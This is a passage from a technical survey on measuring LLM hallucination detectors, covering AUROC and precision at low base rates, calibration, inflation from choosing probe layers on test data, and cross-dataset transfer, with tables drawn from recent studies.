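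AUROC also ignores the scale of the scores. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) chose it for that reason, since a model's stated confidence is often too high but may still rank answers well. Another reason to prefer AUROC is that plain accuracy can mislead when one group is much larger than the other, as *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) points out. If 2.5% of answers are hallucinations, a detector that flags nothing is 97.5% accurate.

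### Precision when hallucinations are rare

The same property that makes AUROC useful for comparisons hides what a user will experience. If π is the base rate,

precision = TPR × π / (TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π)).

Suppose a detector catches 90% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. These are its results on 4,000 answers at three base rates:

| Base rate | Hallucinations caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
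|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 3,348 | 14 | 99.6% | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1,800 | 100 | 94.7% | 0.92 |
| 2.5% | 90 | 195 | 31.6% | 0.47 |

The AUROC is the same in every row, provided that only the proportion of hallucinations changes and the scores within each group stay the same. But at a base rate of 2.5%, two in three flags are false alarms. To get back to 95% precision while still catching 90% of hallucinations, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.12% of correct answers, or one in 820. When hallucinations are rare, a user therefore needs to know how the detector performs at very low false-positive rates. AUROC barely reflects this performance, because the part of the ROC curve below a 1% false-positive rate can add at most 0.01 to the area.

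### Equal AUROC, different detectors

Suppose Detector A scores 70% of hallucinations above every correct answer, and its scores for the other 30% have the same distribution as its scores for correct answers. Detector B scores 70% of correct answers below every hallucination, and its scores for the other 30% have the same distribution as its scores for hallucinations. Both have an AUROC of 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

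| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 70.3% | 3.3% |
| False-positive rate when it catches 80% | 33.3% | 24.0% |
| False-positive rate when it catches 99% | 96.7% | 29.7% |

Detector A is much better for a user who can tolerate few false alarms, and Detector B for one who must catch nearly everything.

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, found similar pairs in practice. Their detectors are language models that read a source and an answer and reply "PASS" or "FAIL", with the probability of "FAIL" as the score. They ran each model both with and without writing out its reasoning before the verdict.

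| Detector and dataset | AUROC, direct | AUROC, reasoning | Caught at 1% FPR, direct | Caught at 1% FPR, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HaluEval | 0.922 | 0.923 | 61.0% | 36.0% |
| Lynx-8B, HaluEval | 0.900 | 0.900 | 55.6% | 43.5% |
| K2-Think, RAGTruth | 0.873 | 0.877 | 21.9% | 1.9% |
| QwQ-32B, average of six datasets | 0.889 | 0.921 | 51.8% | 39.2% |

Detection with reasoning has an equal or higher AUROC in every row, but it catches fewer hallucinations at a 1% false-positive rate. Chegini and colleagues explain that reasoning pushes scores towards 0 and 1, so a wrongly flagged answer often scores as high as a real hallucination. Reasoning did help on some datasets, such as CovidQA, where QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of hallucinations with reasoning and 26.6% without.

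The comparison on RAGTruth is less precise than the others. Its percentages fit a test set of 160 hallucinations and 740 correct answers. If so, the 1% limit allows only seven false alarms, and K2-Think caught 35 hallucinations without reasoning and 3 with it. The thresholds were also set using the test answers, so a user who set one in advance would not get exactly these rates.

A summary taken at a single threshold can hide just as much. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports how well several models judged whether 2,675 answers were faithful to a source. Three of them, pplx, jev and gpt-6-sol, had almost the same balanced accuracy (82.5% to 82.7%), which is the average of the share of hallucinations caught and the share of correct answers passed. But their false-positive rates were 3.2%, 14.4% and 28.8%, and they missed 31.5%, 20.6%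 and 5.9% of the hallucinations, respectively. If 2.5% of answers were hallucinations, their precisions would be 35%, 12% and 8%.

A detector with an AUROC that looks good can still make a model withhold many correct answers. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, found that published AUROCs for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model that gets 25% of questions wrong and withholds its least confident answers until only 5% are wrong, which means catching 80% of the errors. The model has to withhold 52% of its correct answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The share falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher. It also depends on how the scores are spread. Detectors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.85, but they would withhold 33% and 24% of correct answers, respectively.

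### Ranking well and being calibrated

AUROC doesn't measure whether a score is a calibrated probability. Calibration is usually measured with the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we group answers into bins by score and take the gap in each bin between the average score and the observed share of hallucinations. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin.

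A detector can have a low calibration error and a poor AUROC, or the reverse. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that states 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration error is 0 and its AUROC is 0.5. Conversely, a detector that gives every hallucination a score of 0.2 and every correct answer 0.1 has an AUROC of 1.0, but if half the answers are hallucinations, its calibration error is 0.45.

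People who favour AUROC can answer that poor calibration is easier to repair than poor ranking. *Pinocchio* (2026), which estimates a model's uncertainty from outside the model, used about 100 labelled examples to cut the calibration error from 0.271 to 0.050. It did this with Platt scaling, the second sigmoid described earlier, which leaves AUROC unchanged. The ranking got worse on questions from subject areas missing from the training data, and recalibration did not restore it.

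Because this repair is easy, a low calibration error is also weak evidence that a detector works. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) covers models that state their own confidence. Platt scaling cut Gemma3-1B's calibration error on a set of science questions from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC for models of that size was near 0.5. The larger Gemma3-12B answered 89.2% of the same kind of question correctly, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.509.

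Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a sigmoid, reduced the average number of distinct confidence levels in that study from 20.2 to 5.3, leaving users with fewer thresholds to choose from.

### HalluScan: six detectors on 600 answers

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) measured both properties for six detectors, which work from text that models write, not from internal signals. Four small models, with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, each answered 50 questions from TruthfulQA, 50 from Natural Questions and 50 from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, for a total of 600 answers.

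| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-evaluation | The model rates its own claims as doubtful | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Self-consistency | Five answers to the same question disagree | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| Entailment | A small separate model finds the claims unsupported | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers have many different meanings | 0.527 | 0.083 |
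| Judge | A language model finds the claims unsupported | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Retrieval | Retrieved documents do not support the claims | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Semantic entropy had by far the lowest calibration error but barely ranked answers better than chance. Cherif suggests that its probabilities may be more useful than those of self-evaluation in systems that weigh risks. But about 57% of the 600 answers were hallucinations, so a detector that gave every answer a score of 0.57 would have a calibration error close to 0 but would not help anyone decide which answers to check.

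Semantic entropy, the judge and retrieval originally scored correct answers as slightly more suspect than hallucinations. Cherif attributes the semantic entropy result to small models repeating the same misconception when they are wrong, which makes their wrong answers vary less than their correct ones. The judge and retrieval gave nearly every answer the same score, so the direction of the difference may be due to chance. The table shows the results after Cherif replaced each score s from these three detectors with 1 − s.

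Cherif does not describe using separate data to decide which scores to reverse. Random scores on 600 answers would usually give an AUROC between about 0.45 and 0.55, a range that includes all three reversed detectors. Reversing the retrieval score lowered its overall AUROC from 0.546 to 0.454 but raised its AUROC on TruthfulQA alone from 0.38 to 0.62, which can happen when datasets with very different hallucination rates are pooled. Reversing scores also changes the calibration error, although Cherif states that it does not.

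Cherif then chose the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset and applied it to the others. The table gives the F1 averaged over the six detectors. The last row gives the F1 from flagging everything, calculated as 2π / (1 + π), where π is the hallucination rate.

| Threshold tuned on | ARC-Challenge (2.5% hallucinated) | Natural Questions (74%) | TruthfulQA (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
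| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None: flag every answer | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Thresholds from Natural Questions and TruthfulQA did about as badly on ARC-Challenge as flagging everything. They seemed to work on each other's questions, but did no better there than flagging everything. A full search on TruthfulQA could have chosen a threshold that flags every answer, so the 0.85 there suggests the search covered only some thresholds. Cherif concludes that the hallucination rates explain the results more than the detectors do, and the last row supports this. F1 also falls when hallucinations become rarer, even if the threshold works exactly as before, as the earlier table of base rates showed.

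The 600 answers are enough to show that self-evaluation and self-consistency rank answers better than chance overall, and that the hallucination rate can differ enormously between datasets. They are not enough to rank the detectors on each dataset, for these reasons:

- ARC-Challenge produced only five hallucinations, all from one model, SmolLM2-1.7B. Self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.932 there, but only 0.778 on the answers from SmolLM2-1.7B alone. Part of the higher figure may come from telling that model's answers apart from the others.
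- TruthfulQA produced only about 14 correct answers across four models. The best result in the study, an AUROC of 0.915, comes from one model's 50 answers to these questions. If four of the 50 were correct, random scores would fall outside the range 0.2 to 0.8 about one time in twenty, and Cherif compared 54 such results.
- The order of the top two detectors depends on the method of averaging. Averaging the AUROCs of the separate combinations of model and dataset puts self-consistency first, with 0.686 to 0.627.

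### An audit of detectors for small devices

A user who picks a detector by its published AUROC assumes that the order of the detectors will be the same on another model. Mittal and Mittal (2026), in *Does the Ranking Hold?*, tested this on two models small enough for a phone or laptop, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both compressed to 4 bits per weight. Each answered 200 TriviaQA questions. The detectors were a score from token probabilities, a simple measure of shared wording among repeated answers, semantic entropy, and SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions among repeated answers. These are the AUROCs with 95% intervals:

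| Detector | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Shared wording | 0.836 (0.746–0.908) | 0.873 (0.767–0.965) |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.723 (0.543–0.883) | 0.856 (0.720–0.960) |
| Token probabilities | 0.718 (0.573–0.838) | 0.887 (0.815–0.946) |
| Semantic entropy | 0.691 (0.499–0.859) | 0.892 (0.798–0.964) |

Semantic entropy ranked last on Llama and first on Qwen, and the rank correlation between the two models' detector orders was −0.80. These data are too weak to support Mittal and Mittal's conclusion that the ranking inverts from one model to the other. With only four detectors, two random orders have a correlation of −0.80 or lower one time in six. Qwen answered just five questions correctly, and Llama twelve. On Qwen, moving one correct answer past 36 of the 195 hallucinations would close the gap between the first and last detector. Mittal and Mittal acknowledge the small numbers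 and describe the result as a counterexample, not a general rule. The more useful finding is that the measure of shared wording did about as well as the two more compute-intensive methods that compare repeated answers.

The labels may also be wrong. On TruthfulQA, the same four detectors had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.59. Mittal and Mittal blame the automatic labelling, which marked about 60% of answers correct when published accuracy for such models is below 30%. Cherif's automatic labels marked 7% of TruthfulQA answers correct, for a group of models that also included Qwen2.5-3B. The samples and settings differed, but a gap this wide suggests that the measured hallucination rate depends heavily on the labelling method. On TriviaQA, an exact-match rule can count a long but correct answer as wrong, and Mittal and Mittal don't report checking their TriviaQA accuracy against published figures.

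Mittal and Mittal also discuss abstention, where a system declines to answer when the score is too high. Suppose an app declines the 20% of questions with the highest scores. This rule needs no labels, because the threshold is the score that a fifth of the answers exceed. AUROC doesn't show which kinds of question the app declines. Mittal and Mittal argue that these change with the detector, so the choice of detector affects which users get no answer.

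The study included no abstention experiment, and its data would have been poorly suited to one. Qwen answered 195 of 200 questions incorrectly, so even if a perfect detector had made it decline 40 questions, 155 of the remaining 160 answers would have been wrong.

### What to report beside AUROC

A report can keep AUROC for comparing detectors and add three figures for people who want to use one.

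A report should give the detection rate at a stated false-positive rate, along with the number of correct answers used to measure that false-positive rate. Ten false alarms among 1,000 correct answers, for example, are consistent with an underlying rate of about 0.5% to 1.8%. The threshold should be set on data outside the test set. Yona and colleagues recommend plotting the whole trade-off between errors and withheld answers, so that readers can choose an operating point based on how they weigh the two.

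Reports should give precision at a stated base rate that matches the expected use, because many test sets are half hallucinations by design. Readers can recalculate the precision for their own base rate if the report also gives the true-positive and false-positive rates. At a 1% false-positive rate and a 2.5% base rate, 64% of Detector A's flags would be hallucinations, compared with 8% of Detector B's.

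Calibration error matters if anyone will read the score as a probability or apply the cost rule to it. The report should state whether the error was measured before or after recalibration and how many labels the recalibration used. It should also give the error of a constant score equal to the base rate in the calibration set, because a detector with a similar error may not distinguish hallucinated answers from correct ones.

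## Does choosing the best layer inflate the results?

A layer sweep trains and scores a probe at every layer and keeps the best one. If a researcher picks that probe by its score on the test set and then reports the same score, part of the score may be luck. How much depends on the number of test answers, the strength of the signal and how similar the layers are.

### The best of 32 guesses

Suppose none of a model's 32 layers carries any information about hallucination, so every probe performs at chance. On n test answers, half of them hallucinations, a probe's accuracy averages 50% with a standard deviation of √(0.25/n), which is 5.6 percentage points for 80 answers. The highest of 32 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean, so the best layer's expected accuracy is 50 + 2.07 × 5.6, or about 62%. With 2,000 answers, the standard deviation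 is 1.1 points and the best layer's expected accuracy is about 52%.

Tuning the threshold on the same answers adds to the luck. These are the expected accuracies when no layer has any signal:

| What the researcher chooses on the test answers | 80 answers | 2,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The threshold, at one layer | 56% | 51% |
| The layer, with a fixed threshold | 62% | 52% |
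| The layer and its threshold | 65% | 53% |

AUROC has no threshold to tune, but choosing the layer with the highest AUROC still inflates the result by chance. The best of 32 useless layers would have an AUROC of about 0.63 on 80 answers and 0.53 on 2,000.

In a real network, each layer adds a small change to the hidden state it receives, so probes on neighbouring layers make many of the same mistakes. If the accuracies of any two layers had a correlation of 0.8, the gain from picking the best layer on 80 answers would be multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), falling from about 12 points for independent layers to 5. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average similarity of 0.81 between the weights of probes on layers in the same stretch of the network (early, middle or late). That figure compares weights, not mistakes, so it cannot be used directly in the formula, but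 it suggests that the mistakes overlap a good deal.

Luck also matters less when the signal is strong. On 80 answers, the AUROC of a probe that guesses at random has a standard deviation of about 0.065, compared with about 0.025 for a probe whose true AUROC is 0.95. Aiersilan, who picked layers by their AUROC on 80 test answers, reported 0.914 for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. If all 32 layers were equally good and their measured AUROCs had a correlation of 0.8, picking the best would add about 0.03. That is far too little to explain the probes' lead over methods that compare repeated answers, which stayed below 0.55, but it could easily change the order of two probes.

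### What nested cross-validation found

If a researcher runs ordinary cross-validation at every layer and reports the highest average, the researcher has used the same answers to choose the layer and to score the detector. Nested cross-validation chooses the layer without using the held-out answers, so the difference between the two scores estimates how much the choice of layer inflated the result.

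Cho and colleagues ran this comparison on two of their 11 models, using TruthfulQA. For Qwen2-7B, the AUROC was 0.910 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.905 with nested cross-validation, a difference of +0.005. For GPT-2-Large, the AUROCs were 0.761 and 0.788, a difference of −0.026. They conclude that selection does not inflate their results.

However, the comparison probably did not test the choice of layer. According to the main text, the inner loop chooses both the layer and the number of dimensions to which the method compresses the hidden state, but the appendix lists only the dimensions, with ten values from 1 to 16. The ordinary figure used a fixed value of 8, so it probably involved no choice that could have inflated it. The negative difference for GPT-2-Large may just mean that tuning the number of dimensions helped. Both differences are also smaller than the standard deviation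 across folds, which was 0.04 to 0.05.

The pattern across layers is better evidence that luck played a small part, because a layer that scored well by luck would usually stand out from its neighbours. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC rose steadily from 0.59 at the first layer to 0.923 at layer 16, then fell gradually to 0.87 at the last.

The drop in Noël's study of mathematical proofs was much larger, at 2 to 12 points, but it combines the effects of choosing the measure, layer, direction and threshold, so it does not isolate the effect of choosing the layer either.

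### A signal spread over neighbouring layers

The largest test of layer choice comes from Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*. They trained logistic-regression probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with 4,135 examples from TruthfulQA, 20,000 from the dialogue part of HaluEval and 5,848 from FaithDial, a set of conversations based on source documents. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the models:

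| Layers read | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | FaithDial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random layer | 0.879 | 0.943 | 0.931 | 0.918 |
| The last layer | 0.895 | 0.936 | 0.917 | 0.918 |
| The middle layer | 0.924 | 0.954 | 0.946 | 0.941 |
| The best layer, picked afterwards | 0.940 | 0.961 | 0.954 | 0.952 |
| All layers, scores averaged | 0.916 | 0.957 | 0.958 | 0.944 |
| Five layers picked by cross-validation, scores averaged | 0.942 | 0.962 | 0.957 | 0.954 |

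Choosing the middle layer requires no labels, so the layer sweep does not inflate its score. The best layer scored only 0.011 higher on average, and that difference includes any real improvement as well as any inflation. The calculation above predicts little inflation for datasets of this size, since an AUROC near 0.94 on 4,135 independent answers has a standard deviation of about 0.004.

The last row of the table is LayerMix, the method that Lee and colleagues propose:

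1. At each layer, run five-fold cross-validation within the training data and record the average AUROC of a logistic-regression probe.
2. Keep the five layers with the highest averages.
3. Train one probe at each of these layers on all the training data.
4. Score a new answer with all five probes and average the scores.

These steps don't use the test answers, so choosing the layers this way cannot inflate the 0.954. With 5,000 examples, scoring every layer took only about 30 seconds, and training the final probes took about 5 more.

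LayerMix also averages five probes, though, which could make up for a small loss from choosing layers without test answers. The ablation results don't include a single layer chosen by cross-validation. The closest evidence is a robustness check in which Lee and colleagues repeated the pipeline with a stricter nested procedure, and the estimates moved by at most 0.010 in any of the nine combinations of model and dataset. They call this bias negligible, and it is small compared with the gap between 0.95 and guessing. But it is about as large as the best layer's lead over the middle one, so a claim that one layer beats another by 0.01 could be an artefact of selection.

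### Why the layer mattered so little

Lee and colleagues attribute the flat results to the form of the signal. They scored each answer by the dot product of its hidden state at one layer with δ, the average hidden state of the hallucinated answers minus that of the correct ones. This score, which uses only one direction, had an average AUROC of 0.834, compared with 0.952 for logistic regression on the whole hidden state.

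Most of the remaining gap comes from correlations between the numbers in a hidden state. If two of them usually rise and fall together, a good classifier should not count them as separate evidence. Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying δ by the inverse of the covariance matrix. A version designed for data with thousands of dimensions reached 0.920, which closes 73% of the gap. A small neural network did no better than logistic regression, with differences of at most 0.002.

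Lee and colleagues also removed δ from the hidden states, and a linear probe fell to 0.499. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because once the two groups have the same average, the best-fitting logistic regression gives every answer the same score. The same drop would occur with any signal that a linear probe can read. The 0.834 is more informative about how much of the signal lies in one direction.

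The same shift appears across a band of adjacent layers. For Qwen2.5-7B on TruthfulQA, cross-validation picked layers 17 to 21, which each scored above 0.93, while the best single layer scored 0.943. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, Lee and colleagues found that layer 16 was best, with an AUROC of 0.94, while Cho and colleagues found that layer 23 was best, with 0.92. When layers score this similarly, the choice of best layer is unstable, but picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly.

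### The limits of paired examples

Both studies used paired examples. The benchmark supplies correct and incorrect answers to the same prompt, and the model reads them instead of writing its own. Lee and colleagues chose this setting so that differences in what the models write would not affect the measurements, and they limit their conclusions to it.

A small pilot applied the δ measured on paired examples to 817 TruthfulQA answers written by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, 447 factual and 370 hallucinated. The AUROC was 0.477, slightly worse than guessing, while a probe on the paired examples reached 0.943. The mean shift for the model's own answers was nearly orthogonal to δ (cosine −0.095). Flat layer curves on paired examples are therefore weak evidence about the curves for a model's own mistakes.

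Lee and colleagues may also have put answers to the same question in both the training and test data. The 4,135 TruthfulQA examples come from 817 questions, about five per question. They describe folds balanced by label but do not mention keeping a question's answers together, as Cho and colleagues did. If they split at random, almost every test answer had another answer to the same question in the training data. Nested cross-validation would not reveal this, because the inner and outer splits would leak in the same way.

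### Where the choice of layer changed the conclusion

The choice of layer matters more when a probe is used on data unlike its training data. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise questions that cannot be answered, such as a mathematics problem with a missing quantity. The probes read the model's internal signals at the end of the question, before it replies, so they identify a cause of hallucination rather than the hallucination itself. The study used six datasets of about 600 questions each.

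In one test, they trained a probe at every layer on all the datasets but one and scored it on the dataset left out. They report the best layer's result but call it an "explicitly optimistic" upper bound, because they used the left-out dataset's labels to choose the layer. The result can still support a negative conclusion, because choosing the best layer can only raise the score and so cannot explain poor transfer.

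In a second test, the choice of layer changed the conclusion for two models. Kamiński and colleagues decided in advance to conclude that a model represents different kinds of unanswerable question separately if the average AUROC between datasets was 0.65 or lower, or at least 0.20 below the average within datasets. They first used the same layer for all datasets in each model, choosing the one with the highest average AUROC within datasets, including those used as targets. Four of the six models met the criterion. When they chose the layer using only the training dataset, all six did. Using labels from the target datasets had made transfer look better than a user could expect.

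Adding two datasets also changed the common layer in three of the six models, for example from layer 20 to layer 29 in Qwen3.5-9B. The lowest AUROC between the mathematics problems and SQuAD's questions about passages was 0.66 at the old layers and 0.38 at the new ones.

The sharpest peaks appeared when probes trained on single questions were applied to conversations in which the user reveals the details one message at a time. The best layer for each of four models had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.85, but it was always one of the first two layers. In three of the models, the middle and late layers, where these probes are strongest on single questions, scored between 0.20 and 0.55. In those three models, a detector using the layer that worked best on single questions would have performed near or below chance.

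Kamiński and colleagues also used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of layers tested. With 32 layers, a result needs a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. Their weakest headline result passed easily, with a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹³. This shows that some signal exists, but the correction does not adjust the best score, which may still be too high.

### A measurement from brain-signal models

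The most direct measurement of the inflation comes from another field. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six models that read EEG recordings, which are electrical signals from the scalp. They trained probes at each stage of a model, then compared the best test score from any stage with the test score of the stage that did best on a validation set. The difference is how much choosing the stage on test data inflates the score.

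They measured the effect of choosing on test data in 36 cases, covering three benchmarks, six models, and two versions of each model, one trained and one with random weights. It raised the peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In 9 of the 36 cases, an intermediate stage appeared to beat the final one when they chose the stage on the test set, but did worse when they chose it on the validation set. For LuMamba on recordings from Alzheimer's patients and healthy people, an apparent gain of 0.006 became a loss of 0.139. In 11 cases a real advantage remained, the largest being 0.202.

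These figures are larger than those for hallucination probes, partly because some of the tests are small or have weak signals. The Alzheimer's test set has only 159 short recordings from four people. Another benchmark asks which of four movements a person is imagining, and no trained model's probe got more than 34% right at the stage chosen on validation data, compared with 25% for guessing. The average of 0.034 is therefore more a warning about such tests than an estimate for hallucination detection.

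Selecting on validation data does not make the choice stable either. For one model on the Alzheimer's recordings, Jeon and colleagues ran the selection twice, and the two runs chose different stages because the validation scores were nearly tied. The measured benefit of pretraining was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other. Neither run used the test set for selection, but either result alone would give a poor idea of the uncertainty.

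### Choosing a layer without labels

Some researchers replace the full sweep with a search that tests fewer layers. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, train probes at a few layers, fit a statistical model to their validation results, and use it to pick the most promising layer to try next. This saves computation, but they still use validation labels to choose the layer, so its validation score can still be too high.

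A rule that ignores the labels avoids that problem. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, a paper presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, choose the layer from the intrinsic dimension of its hidden states. This is roughly the number of independent directions in which the hidden states vary, which is far smaller than the length of the list. The estimate uses the distance from each answer's hidden state to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and to its second nearest, r₂. In a space of dimension d, the ratio μ = r₂/r₁ follows the density

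f(μ) = d · μ^−(d+1), for μ ≥ 1.

The median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's is 2^(1/d), which is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.07 in ten, so in high dimensions the second neighbour is hardly further away than the first. Fitting d to the observed ratios gives one estimate of the dimension per layer.

Across the layers, this number often has a peak in the middle and a higher one near the end. Wang and colleagues suggest that the middle peak reflects meaning, which helps to detect hallucinations, while the later one reflects the wording of the next token. Their rule takes the first effective peak:

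1. List every layer whose intrinsic dimension is higher than that of its neighbours.
2. Starting from the earliest, look at the next seven layers.
3. Discard the peak if the dimension rises at every step across those layers and ends above the peak.
4. Choose the earliest peak that remains, or the earliest of all if none does.

For example, suppose the window is three layers instead of seven and the dimensions are 8, 10, 9, 11, 13, 12, 11, 12 and 15. The peak of 10 is followed by 9, 11 and 13, so the rule discards it because the dimension is still rising overall. The peak of 13 is followed by 12, 11 and 12, so the rule chooses layer 5. Picking the highest dimension would choose layer 9.

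Wang and colleagues compared this with six other rules. They used five question-answering datasets (CoQA, SQuAD, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA) and two summarisation datasets (HaluEval and CNN/Daily Mail). For the questions, the probes read the models' own answers. These are the average AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct:

| Rule for choosing the layer | Questions, Llama | Questions, Mistral | Summaries, Llama | Summaries, Mistral |
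|---|---|---|---|---|
| First effective peak | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.608 | 0.771 |
| Lowest validation loss | 0.725 | 0.846 | 0.591 | 0.712 |
| Least change of direction from token to token | 0.697 | 0.847 | 0.571 | 0.741 |
| Highest intrinsic dimension | 0.684 | 0.807 | 0.600 | 0.734 |
| Hidden states spread over most directions | 0.686 | 0.739 | 0.592 | 0.701 |
| Largest relative gradient | 0.688 | 0.771 | 0.577 | 0.730 |
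| Most consistent gradient | 0.603 | 0.744 | 0.550 | 0.710 |

The first-peak rule had the highest average in all four columns. On question answering it was nearly tied with validation loss, which uses labels and is close to the standard procedure. Validation loss did better on TriviaQA with Llama, by 0.786 to 0.752. The rule's clearest gain was on summaries with Mistral, where it led by 0.059. It also beat detectors that use no trained probe, the best of which averaged 0.620 on questions for Llama and 0.714 for Mistral.

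The rule chooses a layer without labels, but the probe still needs labels for training. The main tables also leave out a probe at the middle layer, which is the simplest label-free rule and came close to the best layer for Lee and colleagues. Wang and colleagues found their rule by inspecting curves from question-answering data, so its success on that data is partly a fit to what they had already seen. Summarisation may be a fairer test, because the abstract for *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* on the conference's website mentions five datasets, which suggests that the summarisation results came later.

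The table also shows that the choice of layer can matter more for a model's own answers than for paired examples. The rules differ by 0.12 on questions for Llama and 0.11 for Mistral, whereas a random layer was only 0.034 below the best on paired examples.

### Random layers as a baseline

A rule for selecting layers should at least beat random selection, but few papers check whether it does. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, ran this check after reviewers had seen their paper. Their detector is meant to find the token where a hallucination begins. It reads five attention modules and five feed-forward modules (the other main part of a layer). They chose the modules where the average hidden states of hallucinated and factual tokens point in the most different directions.

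They repeated the experiment on SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, using one random set of five and five. Precision, recall and F1 matched or exceeded the original figures for all four classifiers. For the simplest one, F1 rose from 0.35 to 0.44 and the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.330 to 0.380. Its AUROC fell from 0.900 to 0.854. They call this drop marginal, but it is larger than the 0.034 difference between a random layer and the best one in Lee and colleagues' table.

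This was one random draw, with one training seed and 265 hallucination starts in the test set, so it cannot show that random layers are better, but it does show that the selection rule had no demonstrated benefit. Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in a related rule, which ranks layers by how far apart the two groups lie along δ. Averaging the top five layers under this rule gave an AUROC of 0.943, against 0.954 when layers were ranked by cross-validated performance. A large difference between the groups' averages does not guarantee that a probe can separate them well.

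### When the risk is real

Inflation is a serious concern when the test set has tens or a few hundred answers, when the true AUROC is closer to 0.6 than to 0.95, and when one layer stands well above its neighbours. Sharp peaks also make it harder to pick the best layer using separate validation data. Suppose one layer has a true AUROC of 0.80, the other 31 have 0.70, and the layers are independent. On 80 validation answers, the highest score among the 31 would be about 0.82, so the researcher would often pick a worse layer. On 2,000 answers, it would be only about 0.72, and the researcher would nearly always pick the best layer.

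To test this directly for hallucination detection, researchers would start with a large pool of a model's own labelled answers, keeping all the answers to one question together. They would draw many samples of 80, 400 and 2,000 answers. On each sample, they would record the AUROC of the layer that scores best on the test portion, the layer that nested cross-validation picks, and the middle layer. They would then use the rest of the pool to measure how well each of those layers really performs. None of the studies above did this. Lee and colleagues came closest in size but used paired examples, and Jeon and colleagues measured the penalty directly but on brain signals.

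A team can also check its own sweep by shuffling the labels, repeating the whole sweep and recording the best layer's score. The average over many shuffles is the score the sweep reaches when there is no signal, and it accounts for the real correlation between layers. If the examples come in pairs, the team should swap labels within pairs. Lee and colleagues report 30 seconds per sweep for 5,000 examples, so 100 shuffles would take about 50 minutes.

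## Does a detector tuned on one dataset work on another?

A detector tuned on one dataset usually works less well on another, and sometimes no better than guessing. It can fail in two ways that need different fixes. It may stop ranking hallucinations above correct answers, or it may still rank them well but the old threshold is in the wrong place.

Suppose that on the original dataset, correct answers score 0 on average and hallucinations score 2. Each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so the best threshold is 1. The table shows what could happen on a new dataset. A balanced accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing.

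| New dataset | AUROC | Balanced accuracy, old threshold | Balanced accuracy, best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scores as before | 0.92 | 84% | 84% |
| Every score is 1.5 higher | 0.92 | 65% | 84% |
| Hallucinations average only 0.2 above correct answers | 0.56 | 53% | 54% |
| Hallucinations average 1 below correct answers | 0.24 | 43% | 50%, or 69% with the direction reversed |

If every score rises by the same amount on the new dataset, a new threshold restores the old performance. About 100 labelled correct answers are enough to set one for a 10% false-positive target, give or take three percentage points. If the scores of correct and hallucinated answers overlap, no threshold will separate them. The user then needs labelled answers of both kinds, either to train a new detector or to combine old detectors with a small new one, as AdaST does. If the ranking is reversed, so that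 correct answers score higher than hallucinated ones, the scores are still informative, but the user needs labels from the new dataset to discover the reversal.

Because accuracy falls in all three cases, telling them apart takes another measure, such as AUROC on the new dataset. This works only if AUROC is computed from the detector's scores rather than its thresholded verdicts.

### A detector that may have recognised the task

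A detector can also do well on its own dataset for a reason that will not carry over to others. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) examined ReDeEP, which had the best published results for answers that draw on supplied documents. ReDeEP's hallucination score rises when certain attention heads attend little to the documents and when the feed-forward modules, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, make large changes to the hidden states.

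The main test was RAGTruth, a set of 17,790 answers that people checked for hallucinations. The answers come from six models and cover three tasks: answering everyday questions, summarising news, and describing a business from a structured list of facts. These are ReDeEP's results on Llama-2-7B's answers, with counts worked out from the reported precision and recall.

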